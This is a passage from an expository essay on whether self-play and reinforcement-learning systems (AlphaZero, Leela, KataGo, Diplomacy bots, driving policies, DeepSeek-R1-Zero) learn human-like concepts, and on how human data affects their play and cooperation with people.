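Early in training, probes could barely recover Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's activations. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer recovered it with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network must represent at least some of the opponent's possible next moves. A second training run gave similar results.

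McGrath and colleagues then asked how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. Piece counts mattered first, from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. When they predicted the estimate from differences in piece numbers alone, the weights for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens moved towards the values that beginners learn from books, which nobody had given AlphaZero.

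The quarter of the variation that an r² of 0.75 leaves unexplained may reflect the probe's limits rather than alien concepts. The network may store a concept in a form that a simple formula can't recover, or spread it over more activations than the probe's penalty allows. Stockfish's score is also only one way to evaluate a position. In all 12 of the extreme errors in which the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before applying its evaluation formula, so the formula can ignore the hanging queen, while AlphaZero's network has to take it into account.

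Even a successful probe shows only a correlation, and it may have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept. A probe for king safety, for example, could be detecting how many attacking pieces are left on the board. McGrath and colleagues say their method can't rule this out. Probes also find only what someone thought to look for, so testing for a list of human concepts can reveal overlap with human thinking but not concepts that people lack.

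### Concepts that human games lack

Schut and colleagues looked for the missing part of AlphaZero's knowledge without starting from a list. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two, by solving

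minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step of the lines

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines, and minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the direction simple. When a plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

The next two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. That version trained on examples and was then tested on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did, and it removed 27.1% of the rest.

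Schut and colleagues checked whether there was anything new to find by feeding 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They then counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In the last shared layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. At the input, the two were nearly equal. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but the evidence is indirect, because the activations for human games come from AlphaZero's network and don't show what the players were thinking.

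Four leading grandmasters (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked through a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then worked through a new set built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
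|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from few answers. With four puzzles per concept at each stage, they work out to 13 correct out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. No comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the second set. Schut and colleagues did run that comparison with the student networks, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random AlphaZero positions.

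One puzzle illustrates these concepts. AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a square near Black's king, provokes a pawn move, and then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it at once. Provoking a weakness like this is an old idea, but the follow-up is unusual. Several moves later, the displaced pawn makes it possible to sacrifice the queen for two lesser pieces and a slow positional advantage. The grandmaster first chose the direct bishop move and, after seeing the analysis, called AlphaZero's version "clever". The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four at first to two out of four afterwards.

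The grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved giving up material for space. They found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected the right move in a later one because Black could try to hold on to the extra material.

Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which considerations it applies in a given position. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches readily between the two sides of the board. If so, much of its supposedly superhuman knowledge consists of familiar ideas, weighted and applied differently. But the study's filters made this result more likely, because they removed any concept that a student couldn't learn from examples before a grandmaster saw it. The study therefore can't show how many such concepts AlphaZero has.

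### Whether the networks look ahead

A network might also differ from people in how it reaches a move. A human player thinks ahead ("if I go there, she takes, and then I give mate"), while a network without a search program could in principle rely on pattern recognition alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this question using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and examined only the policy network, which had learned from the search records of an earlier Leela network.

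The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's answer changed but the weaker network's hardly did. They then ran the original puzzle again, replacing the activations for a single square at a single layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's confidence in the right move collapsed, the original activations for that square must have held information it needed.

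Apart from the altered square and the square of the move about to be played, the destination of the player's following move, after the opponent's reply, had the largest effect. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most influential of the remaining squares was 0.55. A probe also identified the later destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

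Jenner and colleagues changed Leela's activations and found that this changed its output, which is stronger evidence of look-ahead than a probe alone can give. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela considers several lines and handles information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. A forum post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputes that the findings amount to an algorithm or a form of reasoning.

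A real look-ahead mechanism does not always determine the move a network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of the same network would have chosen if the later layers had contributed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could recover the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually switched to a quieter move in its last layers. When the researchers pushed its activations away from safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had missed.

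A researcher who had only the probe would have predicted the wrong move in those puzzles. Leela learned its preference for safety over sacrifice from self-play, where it presumably helps in most positions, so a system can develop a preference that resembles human caution without learning it from humans.

### What professionals learned, and what the programs still miss

Professional Go players seem to have learned from superhuman programs, which suggests that people can understand at least some machine play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman program. The quality of human moves improved markedly after such programs appeared. Professionals also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these were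 better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement may be circular, since players who study with one Go program will tend to play moves that another rates highly. Schut and colleagues say that research on whether chess players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas is still at a preliminary stage.

The evidence so far favours convergence with human play and concepts. Self-play led programs to known openings, known piece values and something like look-ahead, and experts could learn at least some of what was new. The best evidence that the programs differ from us comes from their mistakes.

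Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays ordinary Go badly. Its main trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surround it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe with high confidence until it is too late to save it, whereas a competent amateur would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the study, used the trick without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

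KataGo evidently has something that matches the human concept "this group is alive" in almost every normal game but differs from it when the group forms a ring. Watching its ordinary games would never have revealed the difference. Self-play is unlikely to reveal it either, because the same program plays both sides, and a program that fails to detect the danger to a ring won't try to attack one.

The weakness is also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

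It is less clear that the lack of human data caused this gap. Large rings are also rare in human games, so a network first trained to copy professionals would have had few examples of them and might have the same gap. Testing this would require running the attack on two versions of one program, one trained with human games and one without.

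## Experiments that train game systems with and without human data

Several experiments have nearly isolated the effect of training a program on human games, though none has done so perfectly. In competitive two-player games, human data mainly helps a program learn to play well sooner. In cooperative games, it also affects which good way of playing the program learns.

### Go

Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves, using games from an online Go server instead of self-play. After three days, it predicted the human's move correctly in 60.4% of positions from games it had not trained on, more often than any earlier network they compared it with. A player built on this network was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

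The matching system trained on human data never learned from reward. The experiment therefore compares imitating people with self-play, and does not show what would have happened if self-play had started from the system trained to imitate people.

The two networks were also tested on a separate set of professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after the three-day run and 51.3% for the larger network from the 40-day run. A network that had never seen a human game was therefore only three to five percentage points worse at predicting professionals' moves than one trained only on human games. The gap is somewhat smaller than it might otherwise be, because the human-trained network learned from amateurs and because many Go moves are obvious to any strong player. Even so, such a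 small gap gives only limited support to the suggestion that AlphaGo Zero's play is qualitatively different from human play.

AlphaGo Zero's network was also better at forecasting who had won the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures come from a table in the paper. A sentence in its main text has the comparison the other way round.)

AlphaGo Master, which trained on human games before self-play, is closer to the missing experiment. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, about the score expected from their ratings of 5,185 and 4,858. But Master also used handcrafted features and rollouts, and Silver and colleagues don't say how long they trained it. Any of these differences could explain the result. The match shows that the strongest play did not require human games, but not that human games did any harm. Master won 60 straight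 games against professionals, so a program can start from human play and go far beyond it.

### StarCraft II

Human data made a much bigger difference in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the level of the best human players in 2019. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compares versions of the program that used different amounts of human data. The version with none was by far the weakest. Starting from a network that imitated human players helped a great deal, and penalising the program throughout training for departing from that network helped further.

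This is probably because a program learns very little from random play in StarCraft II. A player makes thousands of decisions before the game ends, and building any army takes a long series of decisions that fit together. A network that imitates people already builds armies, so it can learn from wins and losses which armies are better. Bakhtin and colleagues say that earlier systems such as AlphaStar mostly used the penalty to learn from fewer games and explore more effectively, rather than to coordinate with people.

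Human knowledge can also enter through the reward. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), developers handled the huge number of possible actions in the video game Dota 2 through "careful expert-designed reward shaping", or extra rewards for intermediate achievements. Programs that use no human games may therefore still depend on human knowledge of the game.

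The AlphaStar comparison measures how much human data helps for a given amount of training, so it doesn't show whether a StarCraft program that started from random weights would eventually catch up.

### Why a prior may not matter for the final result

It might, because Go and StarCraft II are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game can have many equilibria, but each player's expected score is the same in all of them.

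The proof takes two steps. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected score when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The second player wants u to be as low as possible. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′)

The first inequality holds because the first player can't gain by switching from x to x′. The second holds because the second player can't gain by switching from y′ to y. So u(x, y) is at least as high as u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria in the argument shows that u(x′, y′) is also at least as high as u(x, y), so the two are equal.

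The score in the middle, u(x′, y), must also be the same, so a strategy from one equilibrium scores the same against the opposing strategy from another. Suppose one program learns from human games and another starts from random weights, and both reach an equilibrium. They may prefer different openings, as AlphaZero's training runs did in the Ruy Lopez, but neither has an advantage over the other. The human prior may have changed how long training took and which of several equally good moves the program plays, but not how well the program does.

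This argument applies only to programs that reach an equilibrium. In the 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues show that a simple version of their learning method reaches one in two-player zero-sum games if it stores a separate value for every position, visits every position infinitely often and gradually reduces its step size. No real program for a large game meets these conditions, so a prior can still affect the result by determining which moves the program tries.

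### Diplomacy with two players

Bakhtin and colleagues tested their method on Diplomacy, a board game about war in early twentieth-century Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their armies and fleets, then reveal their orders at once. A unit can move, hold its position, support another unit's move or defence, or help carry an army across the sea. A player can have up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders each, and so may have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders per turn.

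The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, but a popular variant has only two, France and Austria. This variant has the same map and the same enormous number of actions, but it is a two-player zero-sum game. Bakhtin and colleagues' program, DORA, learned it by self-play from random weights, without human games or intermediate rewards.

DORA played 26 games against five strong human players, who ranked between 1st and 29th in the variant on a Diplomacy website. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which players consider the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices. The sample is small, but it is good evidence of superhuman play.

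DORA, a Diplomacy program, needed help to find good moves without human examples. In one game, an earlier version had an army in the Tyrol and evaluated its position as strong. Its human opponent had more than four million valid combinations of orders, and only two would force the army out with nowhere to retreat. A random choice was very unlikely to find either. The program hadn't considered them, but human players saw them quickly.

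Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a step that takes promising combinations of orders and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. If a changed version does better against the opponent's expected play, the program adds it to the actions it considers. Training with this step led to a rating of 1,023 Elo in internal tests, compared with 927 without it and 956 when the extra combinations were chosen completely at random. When the same group later trained programs for the full game with a human prior, they found the step unnecessary because the prior already provided a wide enough range of sensible actions.

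The theorem describes the equilibrium that self-play approaches in such games, but DORA became superhuman while still far from it. The researchers trained further programs solely to beat DORA, as others later did with KataGo, and the best one won 90.5% of its games, which could not happen against an equilibrium strategy. Adding the search for new actions during play reduced this win rate only to 85.8%.

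### Diplomacy with seven players

In the full game, nobody can win without help. An attack on a defended province usually needs support, often from another player's unit, and whoever orders the support must specify the exact move. The experiments used the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and can communicate only through their orders.

People have developed conventions for signalling through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Russian player might order an army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. The order is impossible because St Petersburg is nowhere near London, but it can suggest to France that France should attack England. The rules don't give the order this meaning, so it works only because the other players understand it.

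In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and players can follow different equilibria without loss. Neither is guaranteed when players need to cooperate. In an invented example, two allies can capture a city if both attack from the north or both attack from the south. Each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. "Both north" and "both south" are equilibria, since neither ally gains by switching alone, but if one attacks from the north and the other from the south, both get 0. In a third equilibrium, each ally tosses a coin to choose a direction and gets only 0.5 on average.

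Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum in the sense that the players' scores always add up to 100%, but the proof only covers games with exactly two players. In a drawn game, a player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. Seven equally good players should average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a version of DORA on the full game, again from random weights. They tested it against SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, which had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, while one copy of SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Both scores are below the 14.3% that seven evenly matched players would average, but SearchBot's is much further below, so DORA's low score doesn't show that it was the weaker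 program.

Identical copies have an advantage in this kind of test because they share habits that an outsider lacks. The most informative result therefore comes from two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. The two versions could not play together, even though they had the same method and amount of training, presumably had about the same skill, and had not learned from people. This suggests that self-play settles on one of many possible conventions, and that chance helps determine which.

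AlphaZero's choice of chess openings also depended on chance, but the choice made little difference. In Diplomacy, a choice that works well among players who share it may be disastrous with anyone else.

This problem comes from needing partners, not just from having more than two players. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play succeeded in six-player poker, where each player mostly competes against all the others.

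### Starting from human play

If human conventions are one equilibrium among many, an obvious remedy is to start training from those conventions. Paquette and colleagues had already tried this with DipNet. They first trained it to predict orders on more than 150,000 human games, and it predicted a unit's order correctly about 61% of the time when given the player's earlier orders for that turn. They then started self-play from its weights. The reward combined +1 for each supply centre gained and −1 for each one lost with a share of 34 points at the end of the game.

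Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2022 that self-play made DipNet stronger against other self-play programs but weaker against programs that imitated people. A DeepMind group then used a training method designed to slow the drift away from human conventions. Their program beat programs trained only to imitate people, both when it played alone against six of them and when its copies were in the majority, but it was weaker than programs that looked ahead.

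The 2021 study tested initialisation more closely. Bakhtin and colleagues started DORA's method from networks trained on human games and called the resulting program DNVI, short for "deep Nash value iteration". In another version, DNVI-NPU, the human policy also kept supplying the list of actions that the program considered during self-play. DNVI-NPU could still learn which actions on that list to prefer, but the list included only actions to which the human policy gave a reasonably high probability.

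Starting from human data helped a lot. One DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, compared with 11.0% for DORA. It also became incompatible with DORA, scoring 3.2% against six copies of it, while DORA scored 2.2% against six copies of DNVI-NPU. The starting point evidently influenced the strategies that self-play produced.

But the advantage shrank as training went on:

| Program | Training updates | Score against six SearchBots | Score against six DipNets |
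|---|---|---|---|
| DNVI | 100,000 | 20.5% | 30.6% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 36.3% | 45.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 28.4% | 35.9% |

DNVI's decline could be noise, since each score has a standard error of at least two percentage points, but DNVI-NPU's drop of eight to ten points is probably real. The researchers got their best results by stopping training early.

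Self-play can make a program a worse partner for anyone else even as it gets better at playing with itself, probably because all seven players are copies that change together. In the invented game, suppose both allies begin with the northern convention and gradually shift to the southern one. As long as they shift together, they keep capturing the city, and their reward hardly falls even though they have stopped doing what people do.

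DNVI-NPU drifted from human play even though a human policy supplied its possible actions. Its value network learned from games between copies of itself, so its estimates of how a position would turn out increasingly reflected play with non-human partners. The program could therefore choose among human-like actions in ways unfamiliar to people.

### Anchoring to human play

For their next program, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues anchored each player throughout training to a fixed policy, τ, that imitates people, with λ again setting the price of departing from it. The program looks for a good policy, π, by repeatedly comparing its actions with those that the other players might choose. At each step it sets

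π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]

Here Q(a) is the average score of action a so far, and κ is a number that shrinks as the search continues. In the limit, when κ reaches zero, the formula simplifies to the rule behind the earlier noughts-and-crosses example:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The rule also shows how much better an unusual action must be before the program takes it seriously. Actions a and b are equally likely when

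Q(a) − Q(b) = λ × ln[τ(b)/τ(a)]

Suppose people choose b half the time and a once in 10,000, which is about the chance that AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37. The ratio is 5,000, and its natural logarithm is about 8.5. With λ = 0.1, action a needs a score advantage of 0.85 to become as likely as b. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so this is nearly the difference between elimination and outright victory, and a would almost never reach it. With λ = 0.0001, an advantage of 0.00085 is enough, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Changing κ doesn't move these thresholds, but it does affect how strongly the program favours the better action once the threshold has been passed.

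Diplodocus uses both strong and weak anchors. When it plans a turn, it models each player's λ as anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the others may be nearly free to maximise their scores or may stay close to ordinary human play. Except on the first turn, it chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, so the anchor barely restricts that choice. The anchor mainly affects its predictions of the other players' actions, and therefore which of its own actions look promising.

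Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 in self-play, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1. Both entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26%, and DORA 13%. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third by Elo, and DORA ranked 32nd.

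Each program played only 50 games, so these averages have standard errors of three to four points. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is still clear, but the results don't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people. One human player averaged 25% over 13 games, and another averaged 22% over 57. DORA used no human data and still scored 13%, close to the 14.3% expected of an average participant in these games with people.

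Diplodocus started from networks trained on human data and was also anchored to them, so it differs from DORA in two ways. Including DNVI in the tournament would have separated the two effects, but it did not play. It did play in a larger test, in which Bakhtin and colleagues retrained all the programs with the same network design and had them play against a fixed set of other programs.

| Program | Use of human data | Score against other programs | Score among people |
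|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting weights | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting weights and the actions considered in training | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Starting weights and human-like opponents in training | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting weights and anchoring | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting weights and anchoring | 29% | 26% |

In the larger test, initialisation alone raised the score by about two points, and adding the anchor raised it by another 13 or 14. Each score had a standard error of one point. However, the test favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight other programs in the collection used the same anchored planning method. The tournament with people is better evidence that anchoring helps, but only the larger test directly compares anchoring with initialisation.

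BRBot shows that a program can benefit from human data even when nothing keeps its own actions close to human play. In its training, one player maximised its score while the other six imitated people. BRBot did much better among humans than DORA, presumably because its training partners could not drift away from human conventions along with it. Diplodocus did slightly better than BRBot, though the difference in the tournament was within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot learned to exploit mistakes that the imitating networks make but people don't.

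The researchers also measured how often each program's most likely orders matched those in about 630 human games not used for training. The match got worse during training for DORA and DNVI, even though DNVI had started from human play. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves well while its score improved. Using the anchored planning method only during play made little difference to a program that had merely imitated people, but the method helped a great deal when the program had also used it in training.

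Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program had played. One said DORA failed to account for vindictiveness and repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia wouldn't attack. Another complained that DORA attacked too many players at once and didn't consider that this would turn them against it. These mistakes concern how people behave more than the rules of the game. All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, although one called Diplodocus-Low very weak. Another thought Diplodocus-Low sometimes made moves that a human wouldn't make but that were better than human moves. If so, a program can stay compatible with human partners and still find strategies that they wouldn't.

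It is unclear whether anchoring would have worked without the human starting weights. In the invented game, suppose people attack from the north 90% of the time and both allies are anchored to this habit. If λ is above about 0.18, only the northern convention survives. But if λ is 0.1 and both allies start by attacking from the south, they continue to do so more than 99.9% of the time, because losing the city would be worse for them than departing from the human habit. A strong anchor can return a program to human conventions, but a weaker one may preserve those conventions only if the program starts with them. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report an anchored program that started from random weights.

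### Human partners in Hanabi and Overcooked

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with betrayal. In fully cooperative games, all players share one score, so it is easier to see whether a program makes a good partner.

Hanabi is a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. Hints are limited, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Programs trained together by self-play develop their own codes for this and reach high scores, but programs from separate training runs often can't interpret each other's hints. The two versions of DORA were similarly incompatible.

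People can find a program hard to work with even when its training discourages arbitrary conventions. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) paired people with a partner that followed rules written by a programmer and with one that had learned by a form of self-play designed to avoid such conventions. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and found the learned one harder to trust and understand.

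In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and must prepare and deliver dishes without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that programs trained through self-play worked very well with copies of themselves but much less well with people. Programs trained with a model of human play were better partners for real humans.

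However, the model of human play has to be good. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, studied how to build one for Overcooked from a small amount of data. A network trained on human games from random weights imitated people poorly, and a program that trained with it became a worse partner than one that used only self-play. They got better results by reversing the usual order, training a network first by self-play across many kitchens and then on human games to imitate people. A program that learned to cooperate with this model did better than all the alternatives.

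The approach assumes that people's play is closer to good play than to random play. If so, the network can learn the basics of the task from self-play and needs the scarce human data only to learn how people differ from ideal play. This fits the finding that AlphaGo Zero predicted professional moves almost as well as a network trained on human games. But Yang and colleagues tested their programs with simulated partners, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well the method would work with people.

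Human data may not be the only way to train programs that cooperate well with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained a set of Overcooked programs in separate self-play runs and saved copies of each at several stages of training. They then trained a final program to cooperate with all the copies, including the early, less skilled ones. Because these partners had different habits, the final program had to adapt to them rather than rely on one convention. It worked better with people than programs trained by ordinary self-play did, and people preferred it. The 2022 Diplomacy paper says that such methods have had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody has shown them to be competitive with humans in large cooperative games.

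### Driving without human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy through self-play, without any recordings of human drivers, and it coped well with human traffic. One might have expected self-play to fail at driving too, because drivers have to share the road and some of their rules are pure conventions, such as which side to drive on.

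Researchers built a fast simulator called Gigaflow and filled its roads with vehicles that all used the same policy. The vehicles drove 1.6 billion kilometres during training. The policy set new records on three independent driving benchmarks, including tests based on recordings of real traffic. In simulation, driving among copies of itself, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The researchers also compared its driving with that of people and found it realistic.

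This is a counterexample to the idea that good behaviour around people requires human data. It is weaker evidence that self-play can discover human conventions, because the simulator and the reward supplied many of them. The vehicles drove on maps with marked lanes, and the reward encouraged them to stay in their lane and face the right way along it. The reward also discouraged harsh acceleration and penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, so the policy did not have to discover that red means stop. DORA's reward, by contrast, contained nothing about how a Diplomacy player should signal an alliance.

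The simulator also weighted the parts of the reward differently for each vehicle, so some were more cautious and others more aggressive. Although the vehicles shared a policy, each encountered neighbours that behaved differently, similar to the varied partners in the Overcooked experiment.

The policy had to learn on its own how to fit in with other traffic, for example when to give way and when to go. Physical circumstances help drivers coordinate in much the way that convention helps Diplomacy players. Two cars that misjudge each other can often slow down and try again, and almost any driver will know to brake for an approaching car. The tests also required less cooperation than real driving does, because the drivers in a recording of real traffic can't respond to the policy's car. It has to avoid them but doesn't have to make its intentions clear to them.

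A more demanding test would remove the conventions from the reward and the maps one at a time. Without marked lane directions, the vehicles would presumably still learn to keep to one side, since that prevents collisions. But the side might differ between training runs, and a policy that had learned to keep left would be dangerous on a road where people keep right, even if it drove safely among copies of itself.

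## Experiments with reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

A Go program with random weights wins half its games against a copy of itself, so it can learn from its first game. A language model with random weights writes gibberish and would almost never earn a reward, so researchers usually apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. Their experiments mostly measure how much training on rewards can change that model.

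### How a language model learns from reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the finished answer, not on the steps that led to it. To determine the reward, a program might compare the final number with the known solution to a maths problem, or run the model's code on a set of tests.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in their case, and a program gives each one a reward r. The method then calculates how far each answer is above or below the group's average:

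A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive A and lowers it for a negative A.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, four correct answers out of 16 give a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The value of A is then 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one answer is correct, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

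All the tokens in an answer share the same A, so a false start in a successful answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. In AlphaGo Zero, the search supplied a separate target for every move.

### What the model has to sample first

The prior affects the result even without an anchor, because the model can only learn from answers it writes. An answer with probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability

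1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer that a model writes with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.16% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 63% chance in 10,000 samples. If two answers deserve the same reward, but the model writes one in 10% of attempts and the other in 0.01%, it will nearly always find the more common one first. Once the model succeeds reliably with that answer, the rarer one has no advantage over the group's average reward, so there is little pressure to adopt it.

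During reinforcement learning, a general habit is easier to find than a particular answer because the habit can appear in answers to any question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained by reward alone after pretraining, wrote about 5.3 million answers during that training. A habit that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear in about 530 of them.

A model with random weights would almost never succeed. Suppose it chooses among 100,000 tokens with equal probability. It then writes any particular ten-token sentence with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Even if 10²⁰ different sentences counted as correct, the chance of writing one of them would be 10⁻³⁰ per attempt, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ over 5.3 million attempts. The odds are this low because the model must write a long answer to earn any reward. If a single token were enough, the same model would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts,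 or about 53 times in 5.3 million.

Reinforcement learning can teach a pretrained model behaviour it almost never showed at first, if the parts of that behaviour are useful separately. For example, a hypothetical model might check its work in one answer out of 100 and, independently, try a second method in one out of 100, so that it does both in one out of 10,000. If each habit helps on its own, reward may raise both to 50%. The model then does both in a quarter of its answers, and a group of 16 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one that combines them. If the habits help only when they occur together, learning them depends on the rare answers that already combine them. Researchers disagree about how often reward creates abilities in this way and how often it only makes existing solutions more frequent. Part of the evidence comes from pass@k studies, which give models many attempts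 at each question.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero in name and in some of its design. Guo and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what it could discover. The model got one reward for a correct result and another for separating its reasoning from its final answer, and neither reward depended on how it reasoned.

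R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues report in their appendix that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many examples of reasoning. Some web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Their claim that R1-Zero explores reasoning "independent of human priors" therefore can't be literally true. They think this exposure during pretraining let the model produce plausible solutions that reward could then select and improve.

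R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, with 16 answers per question. If each answer's correctness carries at most one bit, the whole run provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, of information from results. This is close to the corresponding upper limit for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero got no additional information from tree search, but it started from a pretrained model.

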